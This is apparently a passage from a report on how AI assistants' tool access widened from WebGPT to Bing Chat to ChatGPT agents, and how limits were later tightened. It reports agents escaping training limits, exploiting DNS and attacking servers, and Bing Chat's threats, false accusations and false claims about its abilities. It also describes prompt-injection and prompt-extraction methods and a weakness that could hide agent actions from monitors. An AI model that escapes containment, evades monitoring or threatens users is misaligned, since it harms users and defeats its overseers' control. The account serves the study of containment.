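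The same incident gives some support to moderate limits, because escaping them left traces. By 4 July, the agents had caused an outage on the server. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, blocked one of the routes, removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the server. If the agents had started with open internet access, they would not have needed to attack the server. But the warning did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face later that month.

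Another of Hilton's reasons for allowing web access early was that it would reveal risks while the stakes were low and give organisations practice in dealing with them. The German wiki is a poor example of this, because OpenAI officials had known about it for weeks but the company acknowledged it only after Reuters reported it in September 2026. A company can learn from its own minor failure, but other developers cannot until someone tells them about it.

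He did propose one clear boundary, which was to think carefully before training models on tasks that require real-world side effects. The assistant he wanted to build would work through text interfaces on tasks that required no such side effects. This would rule out training a model to book hotels, but not the paper's own Wikipedia example. Answering a question does not require editing Wikipedia, but the model might learn to do it anyway because it improves the score.

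### Habryka and limits during training

Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish, accepted that restrictions had drawbacks but drew the opposite conclusion. He thought that if a capable model could do great harm with very little access, developers should restrict access heavily, and that a company claiming to lead on safety should be willing to accept the drawbacks.

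He also disagreed that moderate limits were useless. A limit too loose to contain a dangerous model might still keep the model from learning how the outside world works or how to manipulate people. In the notation above, Habryka was arguing that access affects what a model can do once *c* has developed and also how *c* develops, which Hilton's argument leaves out.

Habryka's main objection was to training on the live web. He described WebGPT as roughly "reinforcement learning on the internet" and considered this one of the worst directions for AI research. Such training rewards a model for acting effectively in a complicated environment, where its actions can have permanent effects and people cannot easily supervise them. He worried that others would copy the approach with stronger models, though he did not think connecting GPT-3 to the web was dangerous in itself.

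Limiting a model's actions during training can affect which tendencies it develops, as well as what it can do. A limit added at deployment only restricts what the finished model can do. If a model learns to edit websites to get higher scores, disconnecting the browser afterwards stops the edits but leaves the tendency, which may reappear when someone connects another tool. Habryka similarly said it made little sense to train a system with internet access, then remove the access and hope it was safe.

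Training also involves far more activity than anyone can watch, whereas in deployment a user might notice something odd in the answer. OpenAI ran reinforcement learning in 256 parallel copies of the environment, with 256 steps per copy in each round. The largest model trained for 18 rounds, or roughly 1.2 million steps, including both browsing commands and answers. A harmful side effect that occurred once in 100,000 steps could happen about 12 times in that run.

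The German wiki fits this concern because the agents used the live web to cheat on tasks that OpenAI was scoring. Willison suggests that training may have reinforced knowledge of the wiki, so that later agents could go straight to it. If so, this is the process the 2021 paper warned about. Willison said he would like OpenAI to confirm his explanation.

"Reinforcement learning on the internet" is a less accurate description of WebGPT itself. OpenAI did train some versions this way, but the best one learned from demonstrations and used the reward model to choose between attempts. The paper reports no case in which any version changed a website. Paul Christiano, who also took part in the debate, pointed out that the reinforcement learning based its rewards on people's judgements of answers, not on long-term effects on the internet. This makes training less likely to produce a model with broad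 ambitions in the outside world, but the model would still have an incentive to forge a reference, because the forgery would influence people's judgements of its answer.

A developer can prevent a model from changing real sites while it explores by training it on stored copies of web pages and connecting it to the live web only after training. However, the model's behaviour on the live web remains partly untested, and it may find opportunities there that the stored copies did not contain. The developer would still need limits during deployment.

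### Christiano and the cost of confinement

Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher whom the paper credits with helping to suggest the project, thought Habryka was focusing on the wrong source of danger. He believed that most of the risk of catastrophe came from making models smarter, particularly if they pursued goals in ways people did not understand or only pretended to be aligned, and that web access added little to this risk.

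Christiano argued for using weaker models with more access. A moderately capable model might complete a research task by looking things up, whereas a model without web access would have to be more capable to do equally well. If greater capability is the main danger, the weaker model with the browser is safer. He also worried that confinement could give people false confidence in a smart, misaligned model, since a single leak could then be catastrophic.

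WebGPT's results support the first part of this argument, that web access can substitute for capability. The smallest WebGPT model had 760 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. On TruthfulQA, it gave a higher share of true answers than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which was about 230 times larger but had no browser.

That comparison overstates the effect of web access. WebGPT had extra training from human feedback and could choose the best of several attempts. People graded its answers, while GPT-3's were scored automatically. The test also focused on misconceptions, which a reliable website can often correct. TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, provides a fairer comparison. The largest GPT-3 answered 58.7% correctly on its own and 69.5% when it could use WebGPT's output. WebGPT's training accounts for some of this improvement too, but the browser clearly made the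 same underlying model more useful.

These results don't measure how much danger each option adds. Christiano's argument also assumes that developers will use a weaker model when they give it more access, but in practice they have increased both capability and access. The agents involved in the 2026 incidents were far more capable than GPT-3, yet OpenAI had given them some network access.

Another participant in the debate questioned the choice itself, because a model's capability can vary by subject. Restricting access could therefore produce a model that is excellent at chemistry but ignorant of how companies secure their computers. That would provide more safety than Christiano's comparison suggests, although training on most of the public web already exposes a model to a good deal of material about computer security.

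Habryka and Christiano also put rough numbers on their disagreement. Christiano said he would see things very differently if WebGPT accounted for more than 0.1% of the risk from OpenAI's activities. Habryka thought 1% was more reasonable, partly because the project used about 4% to 5% of OpenAI's research staff. Some of this apparent tenfold difference came from measuring different things. Christiano replied that he had meant only the direct risk, and that he would move towards an estimate based on the project's share of OpenAI's work if he included indirect effects, such as helping OpenAI raise money.

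Christiano suggested that the core of the disagreement might be how much danger a developer removes by withholding web access from a model of a given capability. The answer depends partly on whether there is a long period in which models can do serious damage with open access but cannot escape a well-built container. Habryka thought many plans for AI safety relied on such a period. Hilton was not persuaded by the argument, and Christiano thought developers should avoid building models that would be dangerous if they escaped.

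Researchers could test part of this by giving the same model the same tasks with different levels of access, such as stored pages only, existing links only, any GET request and an open connection, and measuring how often it completed the task and how often it caused or exploited a side effect. To test Habryka's concern about training, they would also have to train otherwise identical models at each level and compare how they behaved when given the same new tools. In the 2026 incidents, some capable agents escaped the limits OpenAI had set, but those limits included a server with an exploitable flaw and, if Willison is right, rested on a mistaken assumption about GET requests. A better container might have held the same agents, so the incidents cannot replace such an experiment.

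## Bing Chat, which could search and end chats (2023)

The argument over WebGPT was about what a stronger model might do with a little web access. In February 2023, Microsoft publicly released Bing Chat, which used a much stronger model with a similarly short list of actions, and within a week it was writing threats to its users. Although the release wasn't planned as a test of containment, it is a rare public case of a plainly misbehaving model that could take very few actions.

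### What the chatbot could do

Microsoft launched Bing Chat on 7 February 2023 as part of a new version of its search engine and described it as an AI copilot for the web (Microsoft, 2023). The chat feature, code-named Sydney internally, ran on an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released.

Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) explains how the system produced a reply. The software sent the model the user's message, the recent conversation, the top search results and a "metaprompt", a set of standing instructions that users did not see. The model wrote its answer from these, and answers based on search results included links to the source pages.

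The instructions stayed secret for about a day. On 8 February, a Stanford student named Kevin Liu used a prompt injection to make the chatbot print them. Marvin von Hagen, a student at the Technical University of Munich, did the same the next day, and Microsoft later confirmed that Liu's text was genuine. *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* (McGregor, 2023) reprints the list. One rule describes Sydney's action as "limited to the chatbox". Other rules allow up to three searches per turn, forbid links from outside the search results, and tell the model not to suggest booking a flight or sending an email, because it could do neither.

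The chatbox rule and the secrecy rule were in the same list, but only the chatbox rule held. The model had no tool that could break that rule, while secrecy depended on the model following its instructions. McGregor compares the model to an improvising actor who accepts whatever a partner introduces and builds on it. On this account, the model's responses depend on both its instructions and what the conversation seems to call for, and it sometimes follows the conversation instead of the instructions.

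Much of what users saw came from the software around the model:

| What the user saw | What produced it |
|---|---|
| An answer, a threat or a declaration of love | The model |
| Facts from current web pages | Searches run by the software, whose results the model then read |
| A reply that vanished halfway through | A filter outside the model |
| A stock refusal in place of the vanished reply | The same filter |
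| A chat that stopped after a fixed number of turns | A counter, which Microsoft added on 17 February |

In Bing Chat, the model could refuse to continue or write that it wanted to stop, but only the software could close the session.

The filter often acted too late to stop the user from reading a threat. Tom's Hardware reported that the chat app erased provocative replies before they had finished appearing, including one saying that the chatbot would make Liu "regret it". The philosopher Seth Lazar recorded a video of the chatbot threatening him and then deleting the message.

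### Three incidents in four days

On 13 February, a Twitter user posted a chat that began with a question about where to see the second *Avatar* film, which had been in cinemas since December 2022. The chatbot insisted that the film was not out yet because it was still February 2022. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft restricts interactions with Bing bot after users receive strange responses* (2023), it suggested that the user's phone, which showed the correct year, had a virus. *Bing Unbound*, a roundup from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that it threatened to end the conversation unless it received an apology. Unlike most of its threats that month, the chatbot could carry this one out, at least by refusing to answer. Doing so would only have denied the user a list of showtimes, and people mostly responded to the exchange with mockery.

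Von Hagen's case looked more serious. On 14 February, he asked the chatbot what it thought of him. It searched the web, found his post containing its rules, and called him a potential threat to its "integrity and confidentiality". It also wrote, "My rules are more important than not harming you." The chatbot could look up what von Hagen had published and write him something frightening, but it could not contact his university, his employer or anyone else. The press covered the threats, but there was no known attempt to harm him.

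Tom's Hardware later asked the chatbot who had harmed it, and it named both students. It wrote that it could retaliate against people who harmed it first. When the reporter asked how, it gave no method and pointed him to suicide-prevention resources. It also proposed suing several news outlets, then noted that it might lack legal standing.

The best-known conversation was a two-hour exchange between the chatbot and the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose, which the paper published on 16 February. Roose asked about its "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of a personality that people hide, and told it to be as unfiltered as possible. It replied that such a self would be tired of the chatbox and want to escape. It then began to list destructive acts, and the filter erased the list. Roose asked what might hypothetically satisfy the shadow self, and the chatbot produced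 a list again. Later it declared that it loved him and repeatedly insisted that he did not love his wife.

The chatbot couldn't carry out the destructive acts, but it could pressure Roose by returning to his marriage for as long as he kept typing. He could close the window, though a lonelier or more trusting user might not have wanted to. Microsoft restricted the length of chats the day after the transcript appeared.

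### Which threats had a tool behind them

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, quotes the second list in *AI #1*, his roundup of the week. The list contains six kinds of destructive act. The chatbot had no tools for deleting Bing's data, hacking other websites, creating fake social media accounts or sabotaging other chatbots. The other two, producing false content and manipulating users into dangerous acts, required only text.

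The four impossible acts are the best evidence in favour of the limit. Microsoft had begun testing GPT-4 in the late summer of 2022, and several rounds of adversarial testing of the Bing product followed. In November, a user complained on Microsoft's support forum about hostile replies from an earlier test version. Microsoft still released a chatbot that threatened people. Von Hagen faced nothing worse than unpleasant text because the chatbot had so few tools.

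There were several explanations for Bing Chat's behavior. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI whom *AI #1* quotes at length, guessed that Microsoft had hurriedly prepared a GPT-4 model with little of the training on human feedback that made ChatGPT polite. Microsoft blamed long sessions. McGregor thought that the hidden rules, the earlier messages and the patterns of human writing online could explain every reply in Roose's transcript. Removing a tool works equally well whichever explanation is correct.

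The incidents are weaker evidence that the limit stopped an attack, because the chatbot never tried to carry one out. A model that describes hacking when someone asks about its shadow self may have no tendency to hack anything. But tool calls are text too, so a model playing a vengeful chatbot could write one as part of the scene. If Bing Chat had been able to send email, von Hagen's safety would have depended on whether the model acted on its threat.

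Bing Chat could not carry out its threats to hack people, but it could still do harm with text alone. In a long conversation with an Associated Press reporter, it compared the reporter to Hitler and claimed to have evidence linking the reporter to a murder in the 1990s. A false accusation of murder can hurt someone if a reader believes it. Microsoft publicly described the trouble as a tone it had not intended, but Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told the AP that it was disingenuous to suggest the failures were just a matter of tone.

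Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, was more worried about what would come next. He described Sydney as the type of system he expected to become existentially dangerous. His prediction could be right even if this version could do very little. It resembles Hilton's point that stronger models need less access to do harm.

### What text and search left open

False statements were the most ordinary harm, and they could occur without a hostile conversation. The Decoder considered some errors in Microsoft's own launch demonstration more serious than the strange chats. The developer Dmitri Brereton had checked the demonstration and found that the chatbot criticised a vacuum cleaner for being noisy, citing pages that contained no such complaint. It also summarised a financial report from the clothing company Gap and gave an operating margin of 5.9%, which did not appear in the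 report. Someone could make a bad purchase or investment because they trusted an answer that looked well sourced.

Citations gave the same false authority to the chatbot's hostile replies. When Tom's Hardware raised an Ars Technica article about prompt injection, the chatbot called the article a hoax. It cited Ad Fontes Media, which rates news outlets, as evidence that Ars Technica was unreliable, but the page it linked to rated Ars Technica as reliable. A user could catch this by opening the link, but the persuasion experiments described earlier give little reason to expect that most users would notice a false claim without checking.

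The chatbot also misdescribed its abilities. It told The Verge, a technology news site, that it had watched Microsoft's developers through their webcams. No evidence supports this claim, and the chatbot's rules gave it no such access. But a user who does not know which tools the operator has connected cannot easily tell an empty threat from a real one, and asking the model does not help. Users may therefore fear hacking even when it is impossible. An operator can reduce this harm by publishing a plain list of what the assistant can do.

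Search also gave Bing Chat a form of memory, a problem that a short list of tools might seem to rule out. The chatbot could not remember earlier conversations on its own, as one user demonstrated by asking it to recall them. But users were posting its strangest replies online, journalists were writing about them, and the chatbot could find those posts and articles. It found von Hagen's post about its rules within five days. Microsoft did not control this material and could not erase it by clearing a session.

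Branwen counted these searches among the likely causes of the erratic behaviour, because they put unpredictable text in front of the model. Searches could also make the model less erratic. Stratechery, a technology blog whose writer spent hours drawing out the Sydney persona, reported that a search often made the persona disappear. Search results filled the latest answer, the model seemed to give that answer the most weight, and it went back to sounding like a search engine. The effect of a search therefore depended on what it found. A page about vacuum cleaners would probably calm the conversation, but an article calling the chatbot deranged might not.

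*Not What You've Signed Up For* (Greshake et al., 2023) showed that text hidden in a web page could redirect Bing Chat once it read the page, and could make it try to coax personal information out of the user. The paper called this indirect prompt injection because the attacker never types anything into the chat. Liu had attacked a chatbot he was using himself, whereas in this attack the user is the victim and may see nothing unusual on the page.

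Their work demonstrated the attack but did not measure how often it happened to ordinary users. It did show that reading a planted text was enough for the attack to work. In the Lisbon example, a planted review could have made Bing Chat ask for the family's passport numbers to "check availability".

Cristiano Giardina later used the same weakness in a website called "Bring Sydney Back". Text on the page, in a colour visitors could not see, overrode Microsoft's instructions and brought back the old persona.

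### Five turns a session

Microsoft responded on 17 February with *The new Bing & Edge*, which announced a maximum of five turns per session and 50 per day. A turn is one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, and the software cleared the earlier messages so they would not confuse the model. Microsoft wrote that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations ran to 50 or more messages.

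The cap limited how far a single conversation could develop but left the chatbot's tools unchanged. A user could still open ten sessions of five turns in a day, and the chatbot could search in all of them. Limiting the length of sessions made sense because Microsoft had linked the worst replies to sessions of 15 or more questions. Roose's two-hour exchange could not have happened under the cap. He had asked friendly questions for many turns before the chatbot declared its love, and he would have had to start over after every fifth turn.

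The cap did not prevent failures that occurred within a few turns. Bing gave the false date in the Avatar dispute in answer to a simple question about showtimes, and it threatened von Hagen after little more than a direct question and a search. Invented financial figures can appear in a first answer, and a hidden instruction can take effect as soon as the chatbot reads the page. The cap may have made these failures less dramatic by cutting off the argument that followed.

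Microsoft also gave the chatbot new instructions to refuse questions about life, existence or sentience, and to end the conversation when it disagreed with the user. Chats now closed when someone asked about its feelings. Bing Chat's instruction to end conversations was much broader than the power Anthropic later gave its Claude models to end abusive chats. Ending a conversation protects people from further abuse but also prevents them from correcting a mistake, as it would have in the Avatar dispute, where the user was right.

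Bing Chat displayed buttons with suggested replies after each answer, and the model wrote the text on them. Soon after the restrictions began, a Reddit user posted an exchange in which the chatbot appeared to keep communicating through these buttons when it could not answer normally. Mowshowitz thought this might be a coding error and rejected the idea that the model was hacking its way around the restrictions, but he still called it a security flaw. To stop a model from writing to a user, an operator has to account for every place on the screen where its text can appear.

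By April, Microsoft had described several other protections. Users had to sign in, and classifiers (models that sort text into categories) checked both their messages and the chatbot's replies. Microsoft also built a way to measure harmful replies in large numbers:

1. Experts wrote templates for conversations that might lead to harm.
2. Another chatbot played the user and held those conversations with Bing Chat.
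3. GPT-4 labelled the results, using guidelines that people had refined until its labels largely agreed with those of human reviewers.
4. Microsoft used the labels to calculate how well its protections worked, and updated its measurements when the product changed.

This process can find failures that would not appear in five-turn chats, because the simulated user can keep a conversation going for longer. It can find only the kinds of failure that the templates allow for. It also tests how the model behaves but does not limit what a misbehaving model can reach.

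### How the limits loosened

Users complained that the restricted chatbot was useless, and some said Microsoft had "lobotomized" it. Mowshowitz objected that anyone doing research would keep losing the thread and have to start over. Within days, Microsoft wrote that it intended to bring back longer chats, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*.

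| When, in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| A few days later | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| Early March | 8 | 100 |
| Later in March | 10 | 120 |
| By the last increase | 30 | 300 |

The daily limit doubled in a week. Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* notes that Microsoft made some of these changes without announcing them. Neowin's *Bing Chat now has 120 daily turns* reports that the session limit briefly fell from eight turns to six, which a Microsoft executive called a regression. According to Windows Central's *Everything new for Bing*, Bing had reached 100 million daily users by the time the session limit rose to ten turns, and Microsoft was already testing longer sessions.

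Thirty turns is twice the length at which Microsoft had first found problems. By then the company was relying on its changes to the model, the instructions and the filters to keep long chats civil, rather than on a limit that worked however the model behaved. That may have been reasonable, since the February 2023 incidents did not return on the same scale. But in February 2024, users found prompts that made the chatbot, by then called Microsoft Copilot, threaten people and encourage suicide. Microsoft said that those users had deliberately bypassed its safety filters and that nobody would see such replies in normal use. This response addresses accidental harm better than it addresses the risk to vulnerable users who deliberately provoke the chatbot.

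In *The new Bing and Edge*, Microsoft also announced a test that would let users choose among three tones, from "Precise", with short answers focused on search, to "Creative", with longer and chattier ones. Users could still reach something like the old persona through the creative setting until Microsoft removed the choice in August 2024.

Microsoft added new actions more slowly than it raised the caps, but the additions mattered more. It added image generation in March 2023, then announced a version built into Windows, and by the end of the year had renamed the chatbot Copilot. In April 2025, it added optional memory of a user's preferences and routines, and a feature called Actions, which could buy tickets and gifts and make reservations on the web. Partners for Actions included Expedia and OpenTable.

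The rules leaked in 2023 barred the chatbot from suggesting booking a flight because it could not do so, but two years later booking was an advertised feature. An assistant that makes reservations can turn a planted recommendation into a booking without the Lisbon family acting on it, unless it has to ask them first.

Microsoft had also replaced the underlying model by then, so Sydney's behaviour is poor evidence of how the newer assistant would use these tools. In 2023, users were safe from a hostile model's wider threats because it had no means of carrying them out, whereas by 2025 some of that safety depended on the model and on the checks around each action.

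In March 2026, Microsoft announced that partner apps, such as Canva and Monday.com, would work inside Copilot chats. In August, it announced that it would merge the consumer chatbot, which is descended from Bing Chat, with Microsoft 365 Copilot, its workplace assistant. The merger removes some features, including group chats and a research mode, but makes the chatbot part of a product that works with people's documents and email.

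## How ChatGPT went from reading web pages to acting on them (2023 to 2026)

Microsoft's chatbot went from searching to making bookings in about two years. OpenAI took ChatGPT in the same direction but published more than Microsoft about the limits it set and why. In March 2023, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a browser that could only read web pages. By December 2026, ChatGPT's assistants could sign in to websites, spend money and start work without being asked.

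### A browser that could not fill in forms

The plugin announcement of March 2023 introduced two main tools from OpenAI and a dozen from other companies, with very different limits.

ChatGPT's browser, which grew out of WebGPT, could send only GET requests, so it could not submit forms. OpenAI excluded form submission and other "transactional" operations because they had "more surface area for security and safety issues". The browser also ran separately from the rest of OpenAI's systems and did not visit pages whose owners had asked automated visitors to stay away. ChatGPT showed users which sites it had visited so that they could check its answers.

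OpenAI's other tool, the code interpreter, let the model write and run Python programs. The programs ran in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, behind a firewall that blocked the internet. A program could analyse a spreadsheet the user had uploaded but could not send it anywhere. OpenAI admitted that blocking internet access made the tool less useful and called the restriction "the right initial tradeoff".

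The plugins from other companies could take actions, and OpenAI mentioned booking flights and ordering food as uses. The launch partners included Expedia, OpenTable and Instacart. Users chose which plugins to switch on, and OpenAI described the plugins as acting on a user's explicit request. The main technical control was the API, the set of operations that each company's server would accept from ChatGPT. If a restaurant service offered only "find a table" and "reserve a table", the model could do only those two things through its plugin.

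The GET-only rule therefore applied to only one of ChatGPT's tools. If a user switched on both the browser and an email plugin, the model could read a hostile page with one and send a message with the other. OpenAI's testers found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails, carry out sophisticated prompt injections and misuse the information they received. The company also warned that mistaken or misaligned actions could do more damage as models moved into new areas.

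Few people seem to have wanted the plugins. By June 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly said that they lacked product-market fit, meaning a solid base of users. In *ChatGPT Plugins Don't Have PMF*, Willison (2023) wrote that this matched his experience. He used the browser and the code interpreter every day but had not stuck with any outside plugin. He also quoted the observation that people who know what they want can often get it with a few clicks on the website. One programmer's habits are weak evidence about millions of users, but the two tools he kept using had the tightest limits. OpenAI later retired plugins.

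### Clicking, typing and buying

OpenAI's next attempt to let ChatGPT act did not need a plugin. *Introducing Operator* (2025) presented an agent that could look at a web page in its own browser and type, click and scroll. According to OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), the model behind it combined GPT-4o's ability to interpret images with reinforcement learning, and OpenAI trained it to use the same buttons, menus and text fields as people.

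Operator could submit forms, and it was not limited to operations that a company had approved. If the Lisbon hotel's website had a booking page, a cancellation page and a complaints form, Operator could in principle use all of them without the hotel having to build anything for ChatGPT.

OpenAI now relied largely on the user to prevent mistakes. Operator was supposed to ask for confirmation before placing an order or sending an email, and to hand over control when a site required a password or card number. OpenAI listed the model's mistakes and prompt injection among the new risks. Confirmation is a weaker limit than the one it replaced, because it works only if the model identifies which actions are important enough to need it. The 2023 browser could not submit a form even if the model was completely wrong about what the form did.

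In July 2025, OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) gives the example of planning and buying the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast for four. OpenAI's release notes, *ChatGPT agent* (2025), list form-filling, which the 2023 browser excluded, among the agent's actions.

The agent could also run code in a terminal that had what OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) calls "limited network access", so the offline rule of 2023 no longer covered all of ChatGPT's code tools. Connectors let it read from services such as Google Drive. OpenAI kept and extended Operator's controls, and the agent still asked users to log in to websites themselves. OpenAI acknowledged that the extra tools and larger number of users made the overall risk higher than Operator's. Operator had started with US subscribers to the expensive Pro plan, while ChatGPT agent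 was available to Pro, Plus and Team subscribers and reached companies and universities by early August.

Combining the tools created a risk that no single tool posed. Suppose the family's airline confirmation is in Google Drive. The agent can read the passport number in it through a connector, then follow an instruction planted in a hotel review and type the number into a form on the attacker's site. Without the connector, the number stays in Drive unless the user pastes it into the chat. The 2023 browser could not type the number into a form, though it could still send it in a web address.

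In October 2025, OpenAI released Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in. In *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, it invited users to let ChatGPT act in their own browser. Operator had worked in a separate browser on OpenAI's servers, while a person's own browser is often already signed in to email, shops and perhaps a bank. Axios' *What to know about Atlas, OpenAI's new web browser* (2025) reports that OpenAI warned users that attackers might break the safeguards and "take actions as you on logged in sites".

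Atlas was also more restricted than ChatGPT agent in some ways. TechRound reported that its agent mode could not run code, download files or install extensions, and that it paused on sensitive sites such as banks so the user could see what it was doing. Parents could turn agent mode off. Users could control logins site by site or run the agent logged out.

Running the agent logged out is the closest of these safeguards to the old GET-only limit, because neither depends on the model's judgement. But logging out removes much of the reason for putting the agent in the user's own browser.

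### Starting work without a request

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI announced Dots, assistants that can keep working on long tasks while the user does something else. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Dots AI agent* reports that a Dot could connect to about 4,000 apps at launch and detect events that called for action. In one of OpenAI's examples, a Dot detected that an early tester had not sent an invoice, prepared it, and submitted it once the tester approved.

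By December, Dots could use more than 10,000 plugins, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers*. OpenAI had also given users an activity view where they could watch tasks and stop them, but much of the appeal of a Dot is that nobody has to watch it.

Some of the older safeguards had changed by then. The 2025 agent asked the user to log in, but Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that Dots can sign in through a password manager. US subscribers to ChatGPT Plus could also approve purchases within ChatGPT through a feature called Wallet. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promised assistants that "find ways to help before you ask" and switched Dots on by default for Enterprise customers.

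| Earlier limit | Later change | What OpenAI relied on afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The browser could not submit forms (March 2023) | Operator could use ordinary websites (January 2025) | The user's confirmation of important actions |
| Code ran without internet access (March 2023) | ChatGPT agent's terminal had some network access (July 2025) | Restrictions on that access |
| Plugins acted on an explicit request (March 2023) | Dots looked for work to do (September 2026) | The user's approval for some actions |
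| The user logged in to websites (July 2025) | Dots could sign in through a password manager (December 2026) | The password manager and the activity view |

After all of these changes, ChatGPT still needed the user's approval for purchases. This protects well against purchases the user never wanted, such as an order from an unknown shop. It would do less for the family in Lisbon, because they did ask for a hotel. The assistant would propose the one from the planted review, and they would approve it because the summary wouldn't mention the six steps at the door.

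OpenAI also planned to give Dots their own email addresses, so people could forward messages to an assistant or include it in a scheduling discussion. An attacker might also be able to email the assistant directly, instead of planting text on a page and hoping the assistant would find it. How much this adds to the risk depends on whose messages OpenAI lets through.

### Why the limits widened

Gwern Branwen had predicted this kind of development in his 2016 essay "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs". He used "tool AI" for a system that only gives people information and leaves every action to them, which is close to what this account calls a search-only assistant. He argued that tool AIs would lose out to agents for two reasons:

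1. *Agents are more useful.* A person who has to read each answer and carry it out slows the system down. A company that lets its AI act will get more done than a competitor that does not.
2. *Agents become more intelligent.* A system that can choose its actions can also choose what to look up, which calculations to run, how long to think and what data to learn from. These choices improve its answers, even on questions that require no action in the outside world.

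If both claims are right, an operator who limits a model to answering questions falls behind in both usefulness and intelligence. Branwen concluded that relying on tool AIs would be unstable, since anyone could gain an advantage by switching to agents.

There is good evidence for his claim about intelligence. OpenAI (2025) trained its o3 and o4-mini models to decide when and how to use search, Python and other tools. It reported that combining reasoning with full access to these tools significantly improved performance. With Python, o4-mini scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME, a difficult American mathematics exam. OpenAI cautioned against comparing this score with those of models that had no tools, because a computer makes the exam easier.

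However, getting the exam result did not require changing anything outside the conversation. Python can run offline, and search can be read-only, so an operator could get much of this benefit with the tools OpenAI offered in 2023. Branwen's argument about intelligence explains why a developer would want a model to have better search and calculation tools, but it is a much weaker explanation for letting ChatGPT buy groceries.

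His economic argument better explains the grocery shopping. ITPro's *OpenAI unveils its Operator agent to help users automate tasks* (2025) notes that Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had all announced agents by the time OpenAI released Operator. Axios' *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025) described the companies as "racing to free AI from the chat box", but added that people could already do all the demonstrated tasks easily without an agent. Dots came out a few weeks after Meta's Muse agent topped both Apple's and Google's app stores.

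The adoption figures fit this account, but none measures it directly. Stein's download data, described earlier, showed a large shift towards tools that change something, but mostly among programmers. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers by December 2026, according to iAfrica. That gives OpenAI a very large market for Dots, but far fewer people may use an agent than have access to one. The app-store rankings show that people were willing to try Muse, not that they depended on it.

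Computing demands seem to have held back the Dots rollout more than safety concerns did. Altman told Ortiz that OpenAI had limited Dots to Pro subscribers because it needed a lot of computing power and because a small release would help everyone learn how people used it. About nine weeks after announcing Dots, OpenAI said that more efficient models had made the wider release possible. A limit set because a feature needs too much computing power will tend to disappear as models become more efficient, even if nobody has decided that the feature is safe.

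Branwen identifies a pressure on operators but doesn't say how quickly they must yield to it. The failure of the 2023 plugins shows that more actions do not always make a better product. Customers may also pay for restrictions, particularly if they handle confidential data. OpenAI's optional Lockdown Mode (2026) is aimed at people with such concerns. Laws or the cost of a serious incident could make the restricted version the better business decision.

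### When OpenAI tightened the limits

On 3 July 2023, OpenAI switched off ChatGPT's browsing feature because users could sometimes get the full text of a page by asking for it, which was a problem for publishers who charged for their articles. Browsing returned in late September. This shows that a company can remove a popular tool for almost three months without lasting damage. But OpenAI was protecting publishers' content, and it could restore the feature after fixing the fault. Withdrawing a feature permanently because the underlying model is untrustworthy might be harder.

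The 2026 restrictions were a much more direct response to misbehaving models. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters on any task that could execute code or reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the other work case by case. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research".

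In September, those controls failed to stop another model. According to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), an internal model was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog. It asked an outside chatbot, which it reached by exploiting weak filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses. The chatbot could not identify the person and asked for more information. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a human reviewer began examining it three minutes later. The run continued for about two and a half hours because an automatic shutdown did not happen as expected.

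OpenAI then paused training and internal tool use for its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of agents attack its own research environments, which still had some outside connections for purposes such as logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found flaws in almost every service that gave them limited internet access. Even limited access was evidently much harder to secure than OpenAI had assumed.

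The pause ended on 1 October after 11 days, but training did not resume as before. On 23 October, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer let these models access the internet during training. They would instead learn from stored web pages and simulated websites, according to *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access* (The New Indian Express). This is close to what Oliver Habryka wanted in 2021, when he objected to training WebGPT on the live web.

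OpenAI intends to keep the block until it considers its safeguards adequate, and has set no date for lifting it. Outside checks have so far been partial. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that assess AI systems for dangerous behaviour, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

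This is strong evidence that developers can tighten limits as well as loosen them. OpenAI gave up something valuable while competing with other developers, and it kept part of the restriction after the pause ended. Anthropic had also begun to restrict internet access for its newest models. That may have made OpenAI's decision easier, because a restriction puts a company at less of a disadvantage when its competitors adopt it too.

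It is weaker evidence about products, because the new rules apply to research environments, which Exame distinguishes from the ones customers use. OpenAI announced Dots on the ninth day of the pause, so it was expanding what customers' assistants could do while keeping its own most capable models away from tools. The two decisions can be consistent, since a model in training is less predictable than a finished one with safeguards around it. But OpenAI also has a commercial reason to treat them differently, since customers who lose a feature can cancel their subscriptions, while its researchers have to accept slower experiments.

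### The chance that a limit survives

A simple calculation shows how even moderate pressure adds up. Let *p* be the chance that an operator loosens a particular limit in a given year. If that chance stays the same and each year is independent of the others, the probability that the limit survives *n* years is

*S*(*n*) = (1 − *p*)^*n*

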